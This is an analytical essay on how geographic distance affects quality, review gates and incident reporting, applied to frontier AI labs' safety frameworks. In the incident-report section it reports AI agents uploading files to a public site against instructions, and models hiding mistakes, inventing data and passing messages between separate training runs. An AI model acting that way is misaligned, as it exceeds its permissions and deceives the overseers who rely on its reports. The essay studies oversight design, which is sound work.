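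The researchers knew where each developer worked and who had made each change to a file. They called a file distributed if at least a quarter of its changes came from outside its owner's location. Distributed files had 9.2% more failures on average than the rest.

Distributed files also tended to have more developers, and files with more developers fail more often regardless of where those developers work. When Bird and colleagues compared files with similar numbers of developers, the difference shrank to 4.6%. If distribution made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in 18 (p = 0.056), which is just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The number of developers explained far more of the variation in failures than distribution did.

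The researchers illustrated how little this matters in practice with a file that would have 4 failures if one site had written it and 4.24 if several had. That is a 6% increase, which they treat as a rough ceiling for the statistically significant effects. The figure would be 4.18 with the 4.6% estimate and 4.37 with the original 9.2%. Even 4.37 would mean only about one extra failure for every three such files.

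The results look stranger when broken down by distance. In the table, the comparison is always with files written in a single building.

| Where the file's developers worked | Difference in failures | Difference allowing for team size |
|---|---|---|
| Different buildings sharing a cafeteria | +15.1% | +2.6% (not significant) |
| One campus, different cafeterias | +16.3% | +3.9% |
| Different campuses in one area | +12.6% | +6.3% |
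| Different areas of one continent | +2.6% (not significant) | +8.3% (not significant) |
| Different continents | −5.1% | −3.9% (not significant) |

The largest increases in failures came from splitting work between buildings on one campus, and files written by people on different continents failed slightly less often than files written in a single building. The paper describes the 9.2% increase as a comparison between regions, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Most of the increase seems to have come from people who worked a short walk or drive apart, so it is poor evidence that working across borders lowers quality.

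Bird and colleagues found very little difference in size, complexity, test coverage and other characteristics between the files distributed teams worked on and the rest. This makes it less likely that managers produced the result by giving distributed teams the easy files.

Posnett, Filkov and Devanbu (2011) raised a more technical objection in *Ecological inference in empirical software engineering*. Software has several levels, with small source files inside larger units, and a pattern at one level need not hold at another. In response, Kocaguneli, Zimmermann and colleagues (2013) repeated the comparison on another Microsoft product, Office 2010, in *Distributed Development Considered Harmful?*. This time the difference between distributed and single-site work was statistically significant, but they thought it was too small for practitioners to worry about. Several of the researchers on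 both studies worked for Microsoft, so a replication at another company would be stronger evidence.

Bird and colleagues also drew on earlier work on Vista showing that failures were strongly related to how developers were spread over the organisation chart. They concluded that a project would do better with one compact organisation in several places than with several organisations in one place. If that holds for AI, Google's decision to put its two labs under one chief executive in 2023 may have mattered more for quality than the distance between them.

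### Motorola's defects and Lucent's delays

In one well-documented case, the foreign sites produced fewer defects than headquarters. Motorola had only about a fifth of the staff it needed at its division headquarters in Illinois when it began to build a trial version of a third-generation mobile phone system. It found the rest at its own software centres abroad, as Battin, Crocker and colleagues (2001), in *Leveraging resources in global software development*, describe. Bird and colleagues reproduce the defect rates:

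| Site | Thousands of lines of code | Defects per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|
| Arlington Heights, US (first entry) | 54 | 0.8 |
| Arlington Heights, US (second entry) | 74 | 1.3 |
| Beijing | 57 | 0.7 |
| Bangalore | 165 | 0.5 |
| Adelaide | 60 | 0.5 |
| Tokyo | 56 | 0.2 |
| Singapore | 45 | 0.1 |

Weighted by the amount of code, the American rate was about 1.1 defects per thousand lines and the foreign rate about 0.4. This doesn't prove that the foreign engineers were better, because the sites wrote different parts of the system, some parts are harder than others, and a team that tests more thoroughly finds more defects. But the numbers are hard to reconcile with the assumption that the home site set the standard.

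Distance had a much clearer association with speed. In *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development*, Herbsleb and Mockus (2003) measured how long engineers in two departments of the telecommunications company Lucent took to complete a modification request, which is a request to fix a fault or add a feature. In a department spread over Britain, Germany and India, a request took about 5 days when everyone involved was at one site and 12.7 days when they were at two or more. In a second department, split between the American Midwest and Ireland, a request took 7 days at one site and 18 days across sites. Requests involving more than one site took about 2.5 times as long in both departments, although the departments shared no sites or staff and built different products.

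Distributed requests involved more people, and requests with more people took longer, which seems to explain the delay. Once Herbsleb and Mockus controlled for the number of people and for the size and spread of the change, working across sites had no significant effect of its own.

Their finding complicates the Vista result. If splitting work between sites brings more people into it, then comparing only teams of equal size leaves out part of the harm caused by the split. The full effect of distribution at Microsoft could be closer to the original 9.2% than to 4.6%, though the breakdown by distance still gives little reason to attribute it to national borders.

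Herbsleb and Mockus also surveyed the first department. Staff had to wait for information or a decision from local and distant colleagues about equally often, but the average wait was 0.9 days for a local colleague and 2.4 days for a distant one. In a typical week they dealt with 16 local people and about 5 distant ones, and they had more trouble finding out whom to ask at the other site. They said they helped overloaded colleagues equally at both sites, but reported getting much less help from distant colleagues. They saw no more disagreement about priorities between sites than within them. If the same holds for AI companies, slow answers from headquarters may often happen because staff didn't reach the right person, even when both offices care equally about safety.

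### Why the results differ

Puerto Rican plants did worse than their partners, Vista files developed across sites did about as well as the others, and Motorola's foreign sites had fewer defects than its American one. The kind of work probably explains part of the difference. Software tools can check many aspects of a change in the same way wherever the developer is. If a change made in Hyderabad breaks the build, so that the program can no longer be assembled, people in Redmond can see it too. Microsoft and Motorola each used the same tools at all their sites, while each Lucent site had its own.

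No comparable tool can check a drug plant's discipline. Gray said that many executives do not appreciate the daily discipline needed to keep quality risk low, and that this discipline is harder to monitor offshore. The cleaning record for a vessel may be the same whether the operator cleaned it carelessly or well.

How long sites have worked together also matters. The sites that developed Vista had worked together for years. At Lucent, the British and Irish sites and one Indian site were only about three years old, the company had bought the German site about a year before the study, and the other Indian site was an outside contractor. This could help explain why Lucent's engineers had such trouble finding the right people, but it doesn't explain the drug plants, which had decades of experience. Time seems to help people get to know each other, but it may not be enough to transfer a discipline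 that nobody at the site has seen working well.

Unpredictable work is also harder to split between sites. Herbsleb and Grinter's *Splitting the Organization and Integrating the Code*, another study at Lucent, found that joining the pieces was the hardest part of a project split between sites. Plans and written specifications helped people coordinate at a distance, but only for events someone had foreseen. When something unexpected came up, engineers needed casual conversation, which rarely took place between sites.

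AI development includes both kinds of work. Writing training code is much like writing Vista, and shared tools can catch many of the errors, so the reassuring software results apply best to the engineering. Judging whether a model failed a dangerous-capability test because it lacked the ability or because the test was badly set up is more like the work at the drug plant, so the drug results are a better guide to safety judgements. OpenAI's London office opened in 2023, so it is now about as old as Lucent's British and Irish sites were.

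### Newer studies

Newer studies that compare one company's sites across borders are scarce. For generic drugs, one reason is that researchers often can't establish where a drug was made, so they can't compare plants or firms (Ball, 2025, testimony to the US Senate). Ball, Gray and others identified where 2,443 generic drugs were made. Those made in India were associated with 54% more serious adverse events, such as hospitalisation or death, than those made in the US, according to ScienceAlert. Adverse events are a more direct measure of harm than inspection scores, but the study compares countries, so differences between companies may explain the result.

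Cross-border work has become ordinary in software development. *Taxing Collaborative Software Engineering* (2023), which treats such work as a tax problem, describes a multinational with main development sites in three countries. The company had tried for years to keep each product at one site, but the paper reports that code reviews with participants from more than one country had become a significant part of daily life. The paper measures how common these reviews are, but not whether they catch fewer errors than local ones.

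The best recent evidence on the effects of distance comes from within one country, the United States. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos studied new air routes that cut the journey from a company's headquarters to one of its facilities by at least two hours each way. *Corporate Misconduct and Manager Visits*, their article in Strategic Finance, reports that the facilities' penalties for violations then fell by 23.4% on average. Most of the violations concerned workplace safety or the environment. They compared each facility with others owned by the same company and with other companies' facilities in the same area, so a change in management or the local economy is less likely to explain the fall.

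Heese and Pérez-Cavazos observed only flight times, not the visits themselves, and penalties count only the violations that regulators caught. Their result seems to conflict with the Puerto Rican study, in which distance made no difference. But miles are a poor measure of how hard a site is to visit, and following one facility through a change is a stronger test than comparing 60 plants that differ in other ways. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos expect the same principle to hold across borders, but nobody seems to have tested this.

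### Rare disasters and skipped reviews

A safety framework exists mainly to prevent rare and severe failures, and the Vista figures provide very little evidence about those. The researchers counted failures without separating minor faults from disastrous ones. The sample was also small, with only about 190 files written across continents. Suppose that one in 1,000 files written at a single site causes a disaster, and that working across continents doubles the rate to two in 1,000. Even at the doubled rate, the chance that none of the 190 files would cause a disaster is 0.998 to the power of 190, or about 68%, so a study of this size would most likely miss the increase.

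Failure counts also can't show that a safety review was skipped. If a developer releases a file without the required check and the file works, it looks the same in the data as one that passed every check. Motorola's defect rates and Lucent's delays have the same limitation, and skipping a review would have made a Lucent site look faster.

Drug inspections come closer to measuring skipped steps, because an inspector can object to a missing step even if no patient has been harmed. But the scores in the Puerto Rican study combine many kinds of lapse, so a plant can score poorly without ever skipping a decision about whether to release a batch. To learn whether its London and San Francisco offices skip reviews equally often, an AI company would have to count the reviews due at each office and check how many took place.

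## How review gates work, and fail, across sites

A review can happen on time and still have no chance of stopping anything. The reviewer may lack the skill to judge the evidence, or may know that the launch date will not move. Counting reviews would not reveal this, so a company with several sites also needs to know how each of its gates works.

### The parts of a gate

Suppose a London team wants to start the next stage of training on a model that is already good at breaking into computer systems, and people in San Francisco have to approve the training first. Distance can undermine each of the six things this review gate needs: a trigger, evidence, a competent judge, someone with the power to refuse, a record, and a plan for what happens after a refusal.

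The trigger for a review might be a date, a test score or a planned release. It fails if people at two sites read it differently, which can easily happen. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally called for new tests every three months. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it once finished them three days late and that the policy had defined the interval ambiguously. A later version set a threshold for AI that doubles the rate of progress. Readers could take "progress" to mean gains in what AI can do or in researchers' productivity, so Anthropic clarified it in April 2026. A team abroad may find it harder to notice such an ambiguity because it rarely talks to the people who wrote the rule. It must also keep up with changes. Anthropic put four versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026, so an office working from a saved copy could easily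 apply an old threshold.

Some work may never trigger a gate. OpenAI explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. It monitored models in use inside the company and its largest runs of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, but not every run in which a model could use tools. It widened the coverage after a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. A small experiment at a foreign site could be missed in the same way.

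The judge usually sees the evidence as a summary. A test score means little unless the reader knows how hard the testers tried to get the model to perform well. If a model succeeds at a hacking task on 10% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Testers who allow one attempt and those who allow ten can therefore report very different scores for the same model. Anthropic found that some of its own tests in the policy's first year lacked basic techniques of this kind. Anthropic disclosed the weakness in its internal report, but a hurried summary might leave it out.

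A reviewer must be able to notice what is wrong with the evidence. A company that puts its best evaluators in London and its senior executives in California separates the people who can assess the evidence from those with the authority to act on it. At a small site, the only other person who understands a test may have helped design it, and so can't review it independently.

OpenAI has recently strengthened reviewers' power to stop a training run. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually become safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that someone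 other than the case's author must write a dissent report identifying flaws in the case, and the training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them.

Several vetoes should catch more mistakes than one. If three reviewers worked independently and each had a 60% chance of spotting a dangerous flaw, the chance that at least one would spot it would be 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. But if each wrongly objected to 5% of safe runs, together they would hold up about 14% of them. The reviewers are also not really independent, since they read the same file, and all three could miss a doubt in London that never made it into that file. The dissent report probably helps more with this problem than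 a third veto would, provided its writer can question the testers and look at the raw results.

Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, the company records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. The record is particularly useful to a distant site. Suppose reviewers approve a model on the assumption that it has no internet access. An engineer in another office who wants to connect it can see from the record that the approval would no longer apply. If the reviewers had agreed on a video call and kept no notes, staff in San Francisco might remember that the approval had conditions while staff in London did not.

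A team whose request is refused needs to know what would change the decision. OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 is a fairly good example. The company had found signs that its upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, the highest in its framework. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Many other jobs involving Astra could resume only after moving to more secure computing environments, and safety work moved first. Staff at any site can check whether a job has moved. After a vague refusal, a team may be tempted to resubmit the same file with better wording, or to start the job from another office whose reviewers haven't heard about the refusal. The second workaround is possible only in a company with several sites, so such a company has good reason to apply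 a refusal to the model itself rather than to the office that asked.

### Three questions, eight hours apart

London is normally eight hours ahead of San Francisco. If people in both cities work from 9:00 to 17:30, their working hours overlap by half an hour a day.

Suppose a reviewer needs three rounds of questions before deciding on a training run. Preparing each question, answering it, and making the final decision take half an hour each, for a total of three and a half hours of work. All times in the table are London times, and in the last column the reviewer is in San Francisco.

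| Step | Everyone in London | Reviewer in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| First question | Monday 14:30 | Monday 17:30 |
| First answer | Monday 15:00 | Tuesday 9:30 |
| Second question | Monday 15:30 | Tuesday 17:30 |
| Second answer | Monday 16:00 | Wednesday 9:30 |
| Third question | Monday 16:30 | Wednesday 17:30 |
| Third answer | Monday 17:00 | Thursday 9:30 |
| Decision | Monday 17:30 | Thursday 17:30 |

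An afternoon's work has taken three days, although nobody was slow. If the first question had gone out on a Thursday, the weekend would have delayed the decision until the following Tuesday. The delay is in line with the long waits for distant colleagues that Herbsleb and Mockus found at Lucent.

These delays put pressure on the reviewer. Reserved computing time may be sitting idle, and the London team knows that each question adds a day of delay. The reviewer may drop the third question, even though it might have exposed the faulty test. The reviewer may also be tempted to let someone in London decide, without checking whether that person is qualified or has a stake in the project.

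Most of the delay can be avoided if people anticipate it. If the testers stayed until 20:30 on Monday, they could finish the whole exchange that evening. A company can't reasonably ask them to stay late every week, but it could schedule late evenings for the few reviews that matter most. A reviewer can also send all the foreseeable questions together, though a good third question often depends on the answer to the second.

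Urgent decisions need a different arrangement. Under OpenAI's new monitoring system, the most serious alerts go straight to its safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At 10:00 in London it is 2:00 in San Francisco, so the rule works only if someone on duty has the authority to stop the run. OpenAI has not published where the people with that authority are based. According to 卜, the September guidelines go further and require training to stop automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

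### Microsoft's digital escorts

Microsoft sells cloud computing to the US Defense Department, whose rules allow only US citizens, nationals and permanent residents to access the sensitive data. But Microsoft depends on engineers around the world to maintain its cloud, so it hired Americans with security clearances, known as digital escorts, to work between those engineers and the government's systems. The news organisation ProPublica revealed the arrangement in July 2025, after it had run for nearly a decade.

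An engineer in China would ask to take on a maintenance job. An escort in the US would accept the request, meet the engineer on a video call and enter the engineer's commands into the government's system. The data was unclassified but included material that directly supported military operations. One contractor, Insight Global, had about 50 escorts, who handled hundreds of these exchanges with engineers in China every month.

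The escort system had most parts of a gate. Every job triggered supervision, the system recorded the session, and an escort who suspected something could end it and file an incident report. The weak part was the escort's ability to judge the work. One escort told ProPublica, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell." In January 2025 Insight Global advertised the escort position at a starting rate of $18 an hour, with a security clearance as the main requirement and specific technical skills only "highly preferred".

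People who had helped to set up the system partly agreed. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer, said escorts would have no idea if a script with a harmless name did something malicious. He said their main task was to keep engineers from seeing passwords or customer data. Escorts may well have been adequate for that, but judging whether a command is safe is much harder, and Microsoft seems never to have staffed the gate for it. Federal guidance on maintenance at government premises had required escorts to be "technically qualified", but that requirement was easy to lose when the work moved online.

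Cost was a major reason for the design. Defense officials had suggested that Microsoft hire Americans to maintain the cloud directly. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who dealt with them, told ProPublica that this would have made the service prohibitively expensive, and that escorts were "the path of least resistance". A former employee who worked on cybersecurity strategy said they had opposed using escorts as too risky, and that Crowley and another manager had dismissed the objection. Crowley did not recall the discussion. A project manager who helped hire the first escorts doubted that the pay would attract people with the right skills.

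Microsoft defended the escorts as one safeguard among several. It said its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, that escorts received specific training, and that it used automated code reviews and an internal review by an employee in the US. It also said it had described the arrangement to the government when seeking authorisation. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the system, called the remaining risk minimal. This defence deserves some weight, since a company can tolerate a weak check if a later one works. But Microsoft would not explain to ProPublica how its internal review worked, so outsiders could not tell whether it made up for weaknesses in the escort check. Nobody has shown publicly that an engineer used the arrangement to attack the government, though such an attack would be hard to detect.

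Within days of the story's publication, Microsoft said engineers in China would no longer support the Defense Department's cloud, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review. In August 2025 he announced that the department had ended the practice, sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern and demanded an outside audit of the programme. Removing the engineers in China reduced the risk of espionage, but it would not by itself help an escort judge commands from anyone else.

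In this case, the less skilled people were in the headquarters country. A frontier AI company could create the same gap, even with no threat from spies, by asking executives in California to approve tests that only specialists in London understand. An honest mistake would get through just as easily as sabotage. An AI company's senior reviewers are, however, far more expert than an escort on $18 an hour. Their ability to catch problems probably depends on whether they have time to examine the evidence and know the particular field, such as virology, well enough to doubt it.

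### JPMorgan's losses in London

JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its head, Ina Drew, worked in New York, while traders in London ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. In its 2013 report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed what went wrong. The portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later. By the end of 2012 it had lost at least $6.2 billion.

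The bank had limits that should have forced a review long before then. One capped value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only about one day in 20. In January 2012 the London trades helped push the whole bank over its $125 million limit for four days in a row. Senior managers knew, and the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase to $140 million while the investment office prepared a new risk model.

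The new model came into use at the end of January, and the office's value at risk fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million. Only the method of measuring risk had changed, and the traders went on to make the portfolio much larger. An analyst in the investment office itself had developed the model, which relied on staff entering data into spreadsheets by hand. In May the bank went back to the old model, which raised its figure for the office's average value at risk in the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

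Other warnings had little more effect. The subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and advisory levels between January and April. In February a separate measure projected that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, very close to the eventual loss. The office's senior market risk officer dismissed the figure as "garbage". Drew did not order the traders to stop until late March.

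Distance only partly explains the failure. The alerts reached New York, and managers there had the authority to act on them, but the bank lacked a firm rule for what had to happen after a breach. A breach could therefore lead to a discussion about the limit instead of a smaller portfolio. Distance probably had more effect on the evidence New York received. The subcommittee also found that the London traders had valued their positions in ways that hid losses, and managers in New York were poorly placed to see this.

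The closest AI equivalent of the new risk model would be a new capability test that gives a lower score just as a model approaches a threshold. Replacing a test is often right. Anthropic reported that it once substituted new tasks in its test of how well a model works by itself, although its policy at the time could be read as requiring an amendment first. It believes the new tasks were better, which may be true. A company can protect itself with little effort by running the old and new tests side by side for a while and having someone outside the project explain any difference. If JPMorgan's managers had insisted on this, they would have seen risk estimates of $132 million and $66 million side by side every day and had to ask which was right.

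### What the current frameworks cover

The frameworks of the five largest American developers cover dangerous capabilities much more fully than how a decision moves between offices. The most useful comparison is *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It covers twelve companies' policies as of December 2025. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise its own.

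| Company | Who decides | Work before public release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Company leadership, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group | Safeguards during development for Critical capabilities; new guidelines for training runs; internal use covered in some cases |
| Anthropic | Under version 2, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer; a separate trust can now request outside review | Company remains free to pause development when it sees fit |
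| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Corporate governance bodies | Conditions for halting development; some large internal deployments covered |
| Microsoft, 2025 framework | Executive officers or their delegates | Conditions for halting development |
| Meta, 2025 framework | A leadership team | Must stop development at the critical threshold if it can't reduce the risk |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, while one at the Critical level also needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, can recommend approval, more tests or stronger protection. The company's leadership then makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The veto in the September guidelines is a real change, at least for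 training runs, because one reviewer can now refuse where the advisory group could only recommend.

Staff at a foreign research site may work with a model for months before any customer sees it, so internal use matters a great deal there. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that OpenAI has released, and covers internal use only "in some cases", in connection with risks from a model getting around oversight. OpenAI wrote the framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, so the company may well do more than it requires. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treated research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate protections, which better suits a company with research offices on two continents.

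In METR's comparison, five companies had conditions for halting both release and development, while Amazon and xAI had them only for release. Anthropic's entry is out of date. Under version 3 of its policy, it publishes reports on the risks of all its deployed models. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, can ask for an outside review of those reports and must approve the reviewer. Anthropic's published summary of the changes does not specify whether "deployed" includes models that only its own staff use.

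The policies hardly mention foreign sites. METR compared them on nine elements, from capability thresholds to accountability, and none concerns where the work is done. None of the changes listed in Anthropic's policy history deals with offices or subsidiaries. OpenAI's framework names two group companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC as responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited as responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice. The Irish company's board also oversees the most serious risks for EU purposes. The framework doesn't mention the British subsidiary, although it does research. OpenAI evidently chose which subsidiaries to include based on legal requirements rather than where research is done. The framework also doesn't explain whether the Irish board could hold back a model approved in San Francisco.

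A tester in London would not learn from the published documents who in that office can stop a run, or whom to call when it is night in San Francisco. The companies may have internal rules that cover this.

### Deciding centrally or locally

The best argument for deciding centrally is that a model's risks extend beyond the site that trains it. A model trained in London will serve people in many countries, so it would be odd for its safety to depend on which office reviewed it. A central body sees results from every team and can hold them to the same standard. Its members are also less likely to be friends with the people whose project they might delay. The JPMorgan case partly supports this argument, because an analyst inside the investment office developed the model that made the office's risk look smaller.

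The argument for deciding locally is that local reviewers can learn more about a test. A reviewer in the same building as the testers can ask about their doubts, look at a failed run and ask again within the hour. Lucent's written plans were little help to distant teams when something unforeseen came up, and a strange test result is almost by definition unforeseen. The digital escorts most clearly show the risk of assigning a gate to someone who has the required status but doesn't know enough to judge the work.

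Neither case study settles the matter. The first argument is for central authority, but JPMorgan's managers in New York had that authority and used it to raise the limit. Local reviewers have weaknesses too. In an office with a few dozen researchers, it may be hard to find someone who understands a test, played no part in it and does not expect to work for the project's leader next year.

Wrongly stopping a training run wastes some days of computing time, while wrongly continuing one could, in a bad case, let a model break into outside systems before anyone can respond. It therefore makes sense to let qualified people at any site stop work by themselves, but to require central approval to start or restart it. The central reviewers should also have to hear directly from someone at the site who has examined the raw evidence.

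This arrangement also has drawbacks. OpenAI reported that its new security requirements had caused great expense and delay, and frequent false alarms would add to both. People who stop a run for good reasons but turn out to be wrong must not be penalised, or they will soon leave the decision to staff in San Francisco. The centre should be able to lift a mistaken stop within hours, which again requires someone with that authority to be awake. Google has made central decisions easier by moving the leadership of Gemini to California, but evidence from London still has to reach people in a time zone eight hours behind.

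Delegation can help, and Microsoft's framework explicitly allows executive officers to use delegates. A delegate in London could make gate decisions with full authority while the California office is closed. The company would have to decide beforehand which decisions the delegate may make, what expertise the job needs and how to keep the delegate's pay and promotion independent of the project's success. A delegate picked partway through a review is unlikely to meet those conditions.

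## How incident reports travel from a foreign site to people who can act

Review gates deal with dangers that somebody foresaw. A company learns about unforeseen ones mainly from incident reports. Someone at headquarters may need only one conversation to reach a person who can act. A report from a foreign site usually passes through several people first, and any of them can stop it, delay it or tone it down.

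### One report from Singapore

Suppose an engineer in Singapore is helping a bank set up AI agents that may use only files on the bank's own machines. One agent uploads a spreadsheet to a public file-hosting site so that another agent can fetch it. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a real case in which agents shared a workbook this way despite instructions to use only local files.

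First, someone has to notice the incident. The agents finish their task, so nothing looks wrong unless the engineer reads the logs. Even a company that is looking for incidents can take a long time to notice one. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, presents six cases that the company had observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October 2025. If both accounts are right, OpenAI took more than four months to notice it.

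The engineer must then recognise the upload as an incident and not just a bug, and definitions are little help. OpenAI said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment (AI behaviour that people did not intend), according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. In OpenAI's other cases, models hid mistakes, invented missing data and used an internal software repository to pass messages between training runs that were supposed to be separate. A busy tester could easily mistake some of this for poor performance. If all the examples in the company's guidance come from training, an engineer who works with customers may also assume that it doesn't apply to them.

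Next, the engineer has to decide to report the incident. *International differences in employee silence motives* (2021), which validated a questionnaire in 21 languages, distinguishes four motives for keeping quiet: fear, resignation, prosocial motives and selfish ones. The engineer might fear the bank's anger, expect no answer from San Francisco, want to protect the colleague who configured the agent, or want to avoid extra work. An anonymous form helps with fear but not resignation. An engineer who expects no answer needs to see that an earlier report changed something.

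The local manager, who has promised the bank a working system by the end of the month, blocks the file-hosting site. The uploads stop, and the matter seems closed. The block is a sensible local fix, but nobody in San Francisco learns that the agents behave this way, and other customers' agents keep uploading files.

If the manager does pass the report on, each question from San Francisco is likely to add about a day to the process, as it would for a site in London, because the two cities' normal working hours don't overlap. Readers may also misunderstand the wording, particularly if the writer is using a second language. For example, they could take "The agent found a workaround" as praise. The manager has to know whom to send the report to, which was a common difficulty between sites at Lucent.

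Finally, someone at headquarters decides how serious the incident is and whether to tell other customers or a government. That person may have only a two-line summary to work from and many other reports waiting in the queue.

### What four hand-offs do to a report

The losses add up quickly even if everyone is fairly conscientious. If staff notice and recognise 100 incidents, and 80% of reports make it through each of four hand-offs, only about 41 reach the end. These numbers are illustrative, since no AI company seems to have published its own.

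| Hand-off | What might stop a report | Lost here | Still moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer to local manager | Fear, or a belief that nothing will change | 20 | 80 |
| Local manager to a contact at headquarters | Local targets, or a local repair that seems to settle the matter | 16 | 64 |
| Contact to the team that classifies incidents | Language, time zones or the wrong inbox | 13 | 51 |
| Classifying team to people who can act | Unclear definitions, or a wish to know more first | 10 | 41 |

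Suppose a foreign site sends 100 incident reports through four hand-offs, and 80% of the reports get through each one. About 41 reports would arrive, because 0.8⁴ is about 0.41. Making one hand-off perfect, or removing it, would raise this to 51, while improving all four to 90% would raise it to 66. For 90 reports to arrive, more than 97% would have to get through each hand-off.

A cheaper improvement is a direct channel that lets any employee write to people who can act and who don't work for anyone in the usual chain. If half of the 59 lost reports arrive this way, the total received rises to about 70.

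That figure assumes independence, meaning that the direct channel is equally likely to catch a report whatever stopped it in the chain. This is probably not quite true, because an engineer who is too frightened to tell a manager may also be too frightened to use the channel. If the channel catches none of those 20 reports but half of the other 39, the total is about 60. If the channel also delivers its reports to the same contact at headquarters, it can recover only reports that the local manager stopped. It catches 8 of those 16, the last two hand-offs lose about 3 of the 8, and the total is 46. A channel that looks independent on an organisation chart may therefore add 5 reports instead of 29.

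The figure of 41 also assumes that each hand-off loses a fifth of the reports that reach it. If everyone in the chain would block the same 20 reports and pass on the rest, 80 would arrive. But the missing 20 would probably be the most embarrassing ones, and some of those would be among the most important.

All of these figures exclude incidents that nobody noticed. If staff notice only half of all incidents and the system delivers 70% of their reports, the company learns of about 35% of its incidents.

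### Silence inside one multinational

The best evidence on whether employees of one company speak up in different countries comes from *Breaking the Silence Culture* (Huang, Van de Vliert and Van der Vegt, 2005). It uses a 1997 survey of 136,018 employees in 421 units of a multinational, spread over 24 countries, and leaves out expatriates from the headquarters country.

Huang and colleagues measured silence by counting how often employees chose "No Opinion" in 21 questions about their appraisals, managers, products and internal communication. On average, employees chose it 14% of the time. The researchers expected more silence in countries with a large power distance, where people more readily accept that those above them hold power. They found a weak link. Power distance explained a further 2% of the variation between units after the model allowed for national wealth and individualism.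 Both overlap with power distance, so 2% may understate its importance.

Conditions inside a unit explained considerably more, a further 16%. People withheld fewer opinions in units where they took part in formal activities such as quality meetings, and where they felt able to challenge old ways of working and talk openly to superiors without fear of reprisal.

The results for individual countries give little support to the idea that staff at foreign sites speak up less. Employees withheld opinions 15% of the time in the US, 14% in India, 12% in the UK and 18% in Singapore. These are simple averages, not adjusted for differences in jobs or age, so gaps of a few points mean little.

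Power distance mattered more for which remedies were associated with openness. In countries with a small power distance, formal involvement was associated with less silence whatever the general atmosphere. Where power distance was large, this was true only if staff also felt that management welcomed their views. This suggests that a new reporting form could achieve very little at some sites if local managers clearly don't want staff to use it.

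The study has serious limits as evidence about incident reports. "No Opinion" may be an honest answer, although people who gave it on one subject tended to give it on others. Declining to rate a product in an anonymous survey is also very different from hiding a failed safeguard, where someone could lose a promotion for speaking up. And staff might take part in more meetings because they are already outspoken, rather than become outspoken by taking part.

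A field test gets closer to what happens when someone reports a problem. For *Paper versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School contacted companies' hotlines himself with inquiries about possible misconduct and found that some had obstacles that would hinder a real employee. An AI company could run a similar test every few months by having someone in London or Singapore send in a realistic dummy report at an awkward hour, then recording who read it, when, and what they did.

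### When few reports are a bad sign

Ranking offices by how few incidents they report can penalise the ones that look hardest for faults and reward the ones that stay silent. Suppose one office has 10 incidents and reports 9 of them, while another has 30 and reports 6. The second office has three times as many incidents but looks safer. The same problem affects comparisons of hotline use between world regions, since a low rate could mean good conduct, fear of reporting, or a hotline that nobody has heard of.

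AI companies have an unusual advantage in estimating how many incidents go unreported, because their agents leave logs. A company can search the logs for incidents and check how many of them staff had reported. Suppose a search finds 20 incidents at one site, staff there reported 12, and 6 appear on both lists. Staff therefore reported 30% of the incidents that the search found. If they reported the same share of all incidents, there were about 40 in total. The two lists together contain 26, so about 14 incidents are on neither list.

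This method, which ecologists use to count fish in a lake, assumes that the search and the staff find incidents independently. If both tend to catch the most conspicuous incidents, their lists overlap too much and the true total is higher than 40. The estimate is still far more useful than a raw count, and a company could make one for each site.

### Fumes at an Alcoa plant in Mexico

Alcoa, the American aluminium company, had an excellent reputation for safety in the 1990s under its chief executive, Paul O'Neill. According to Charles Duhigg's *The Power of Habit* (2012), a nun said at the 1996 shareholders' meeting that fumes were making workers ill at an Alcoa plant in Ciudad Acuña, Mexico. O'Neill denied it and showed the meeting the plant's very good safety records.

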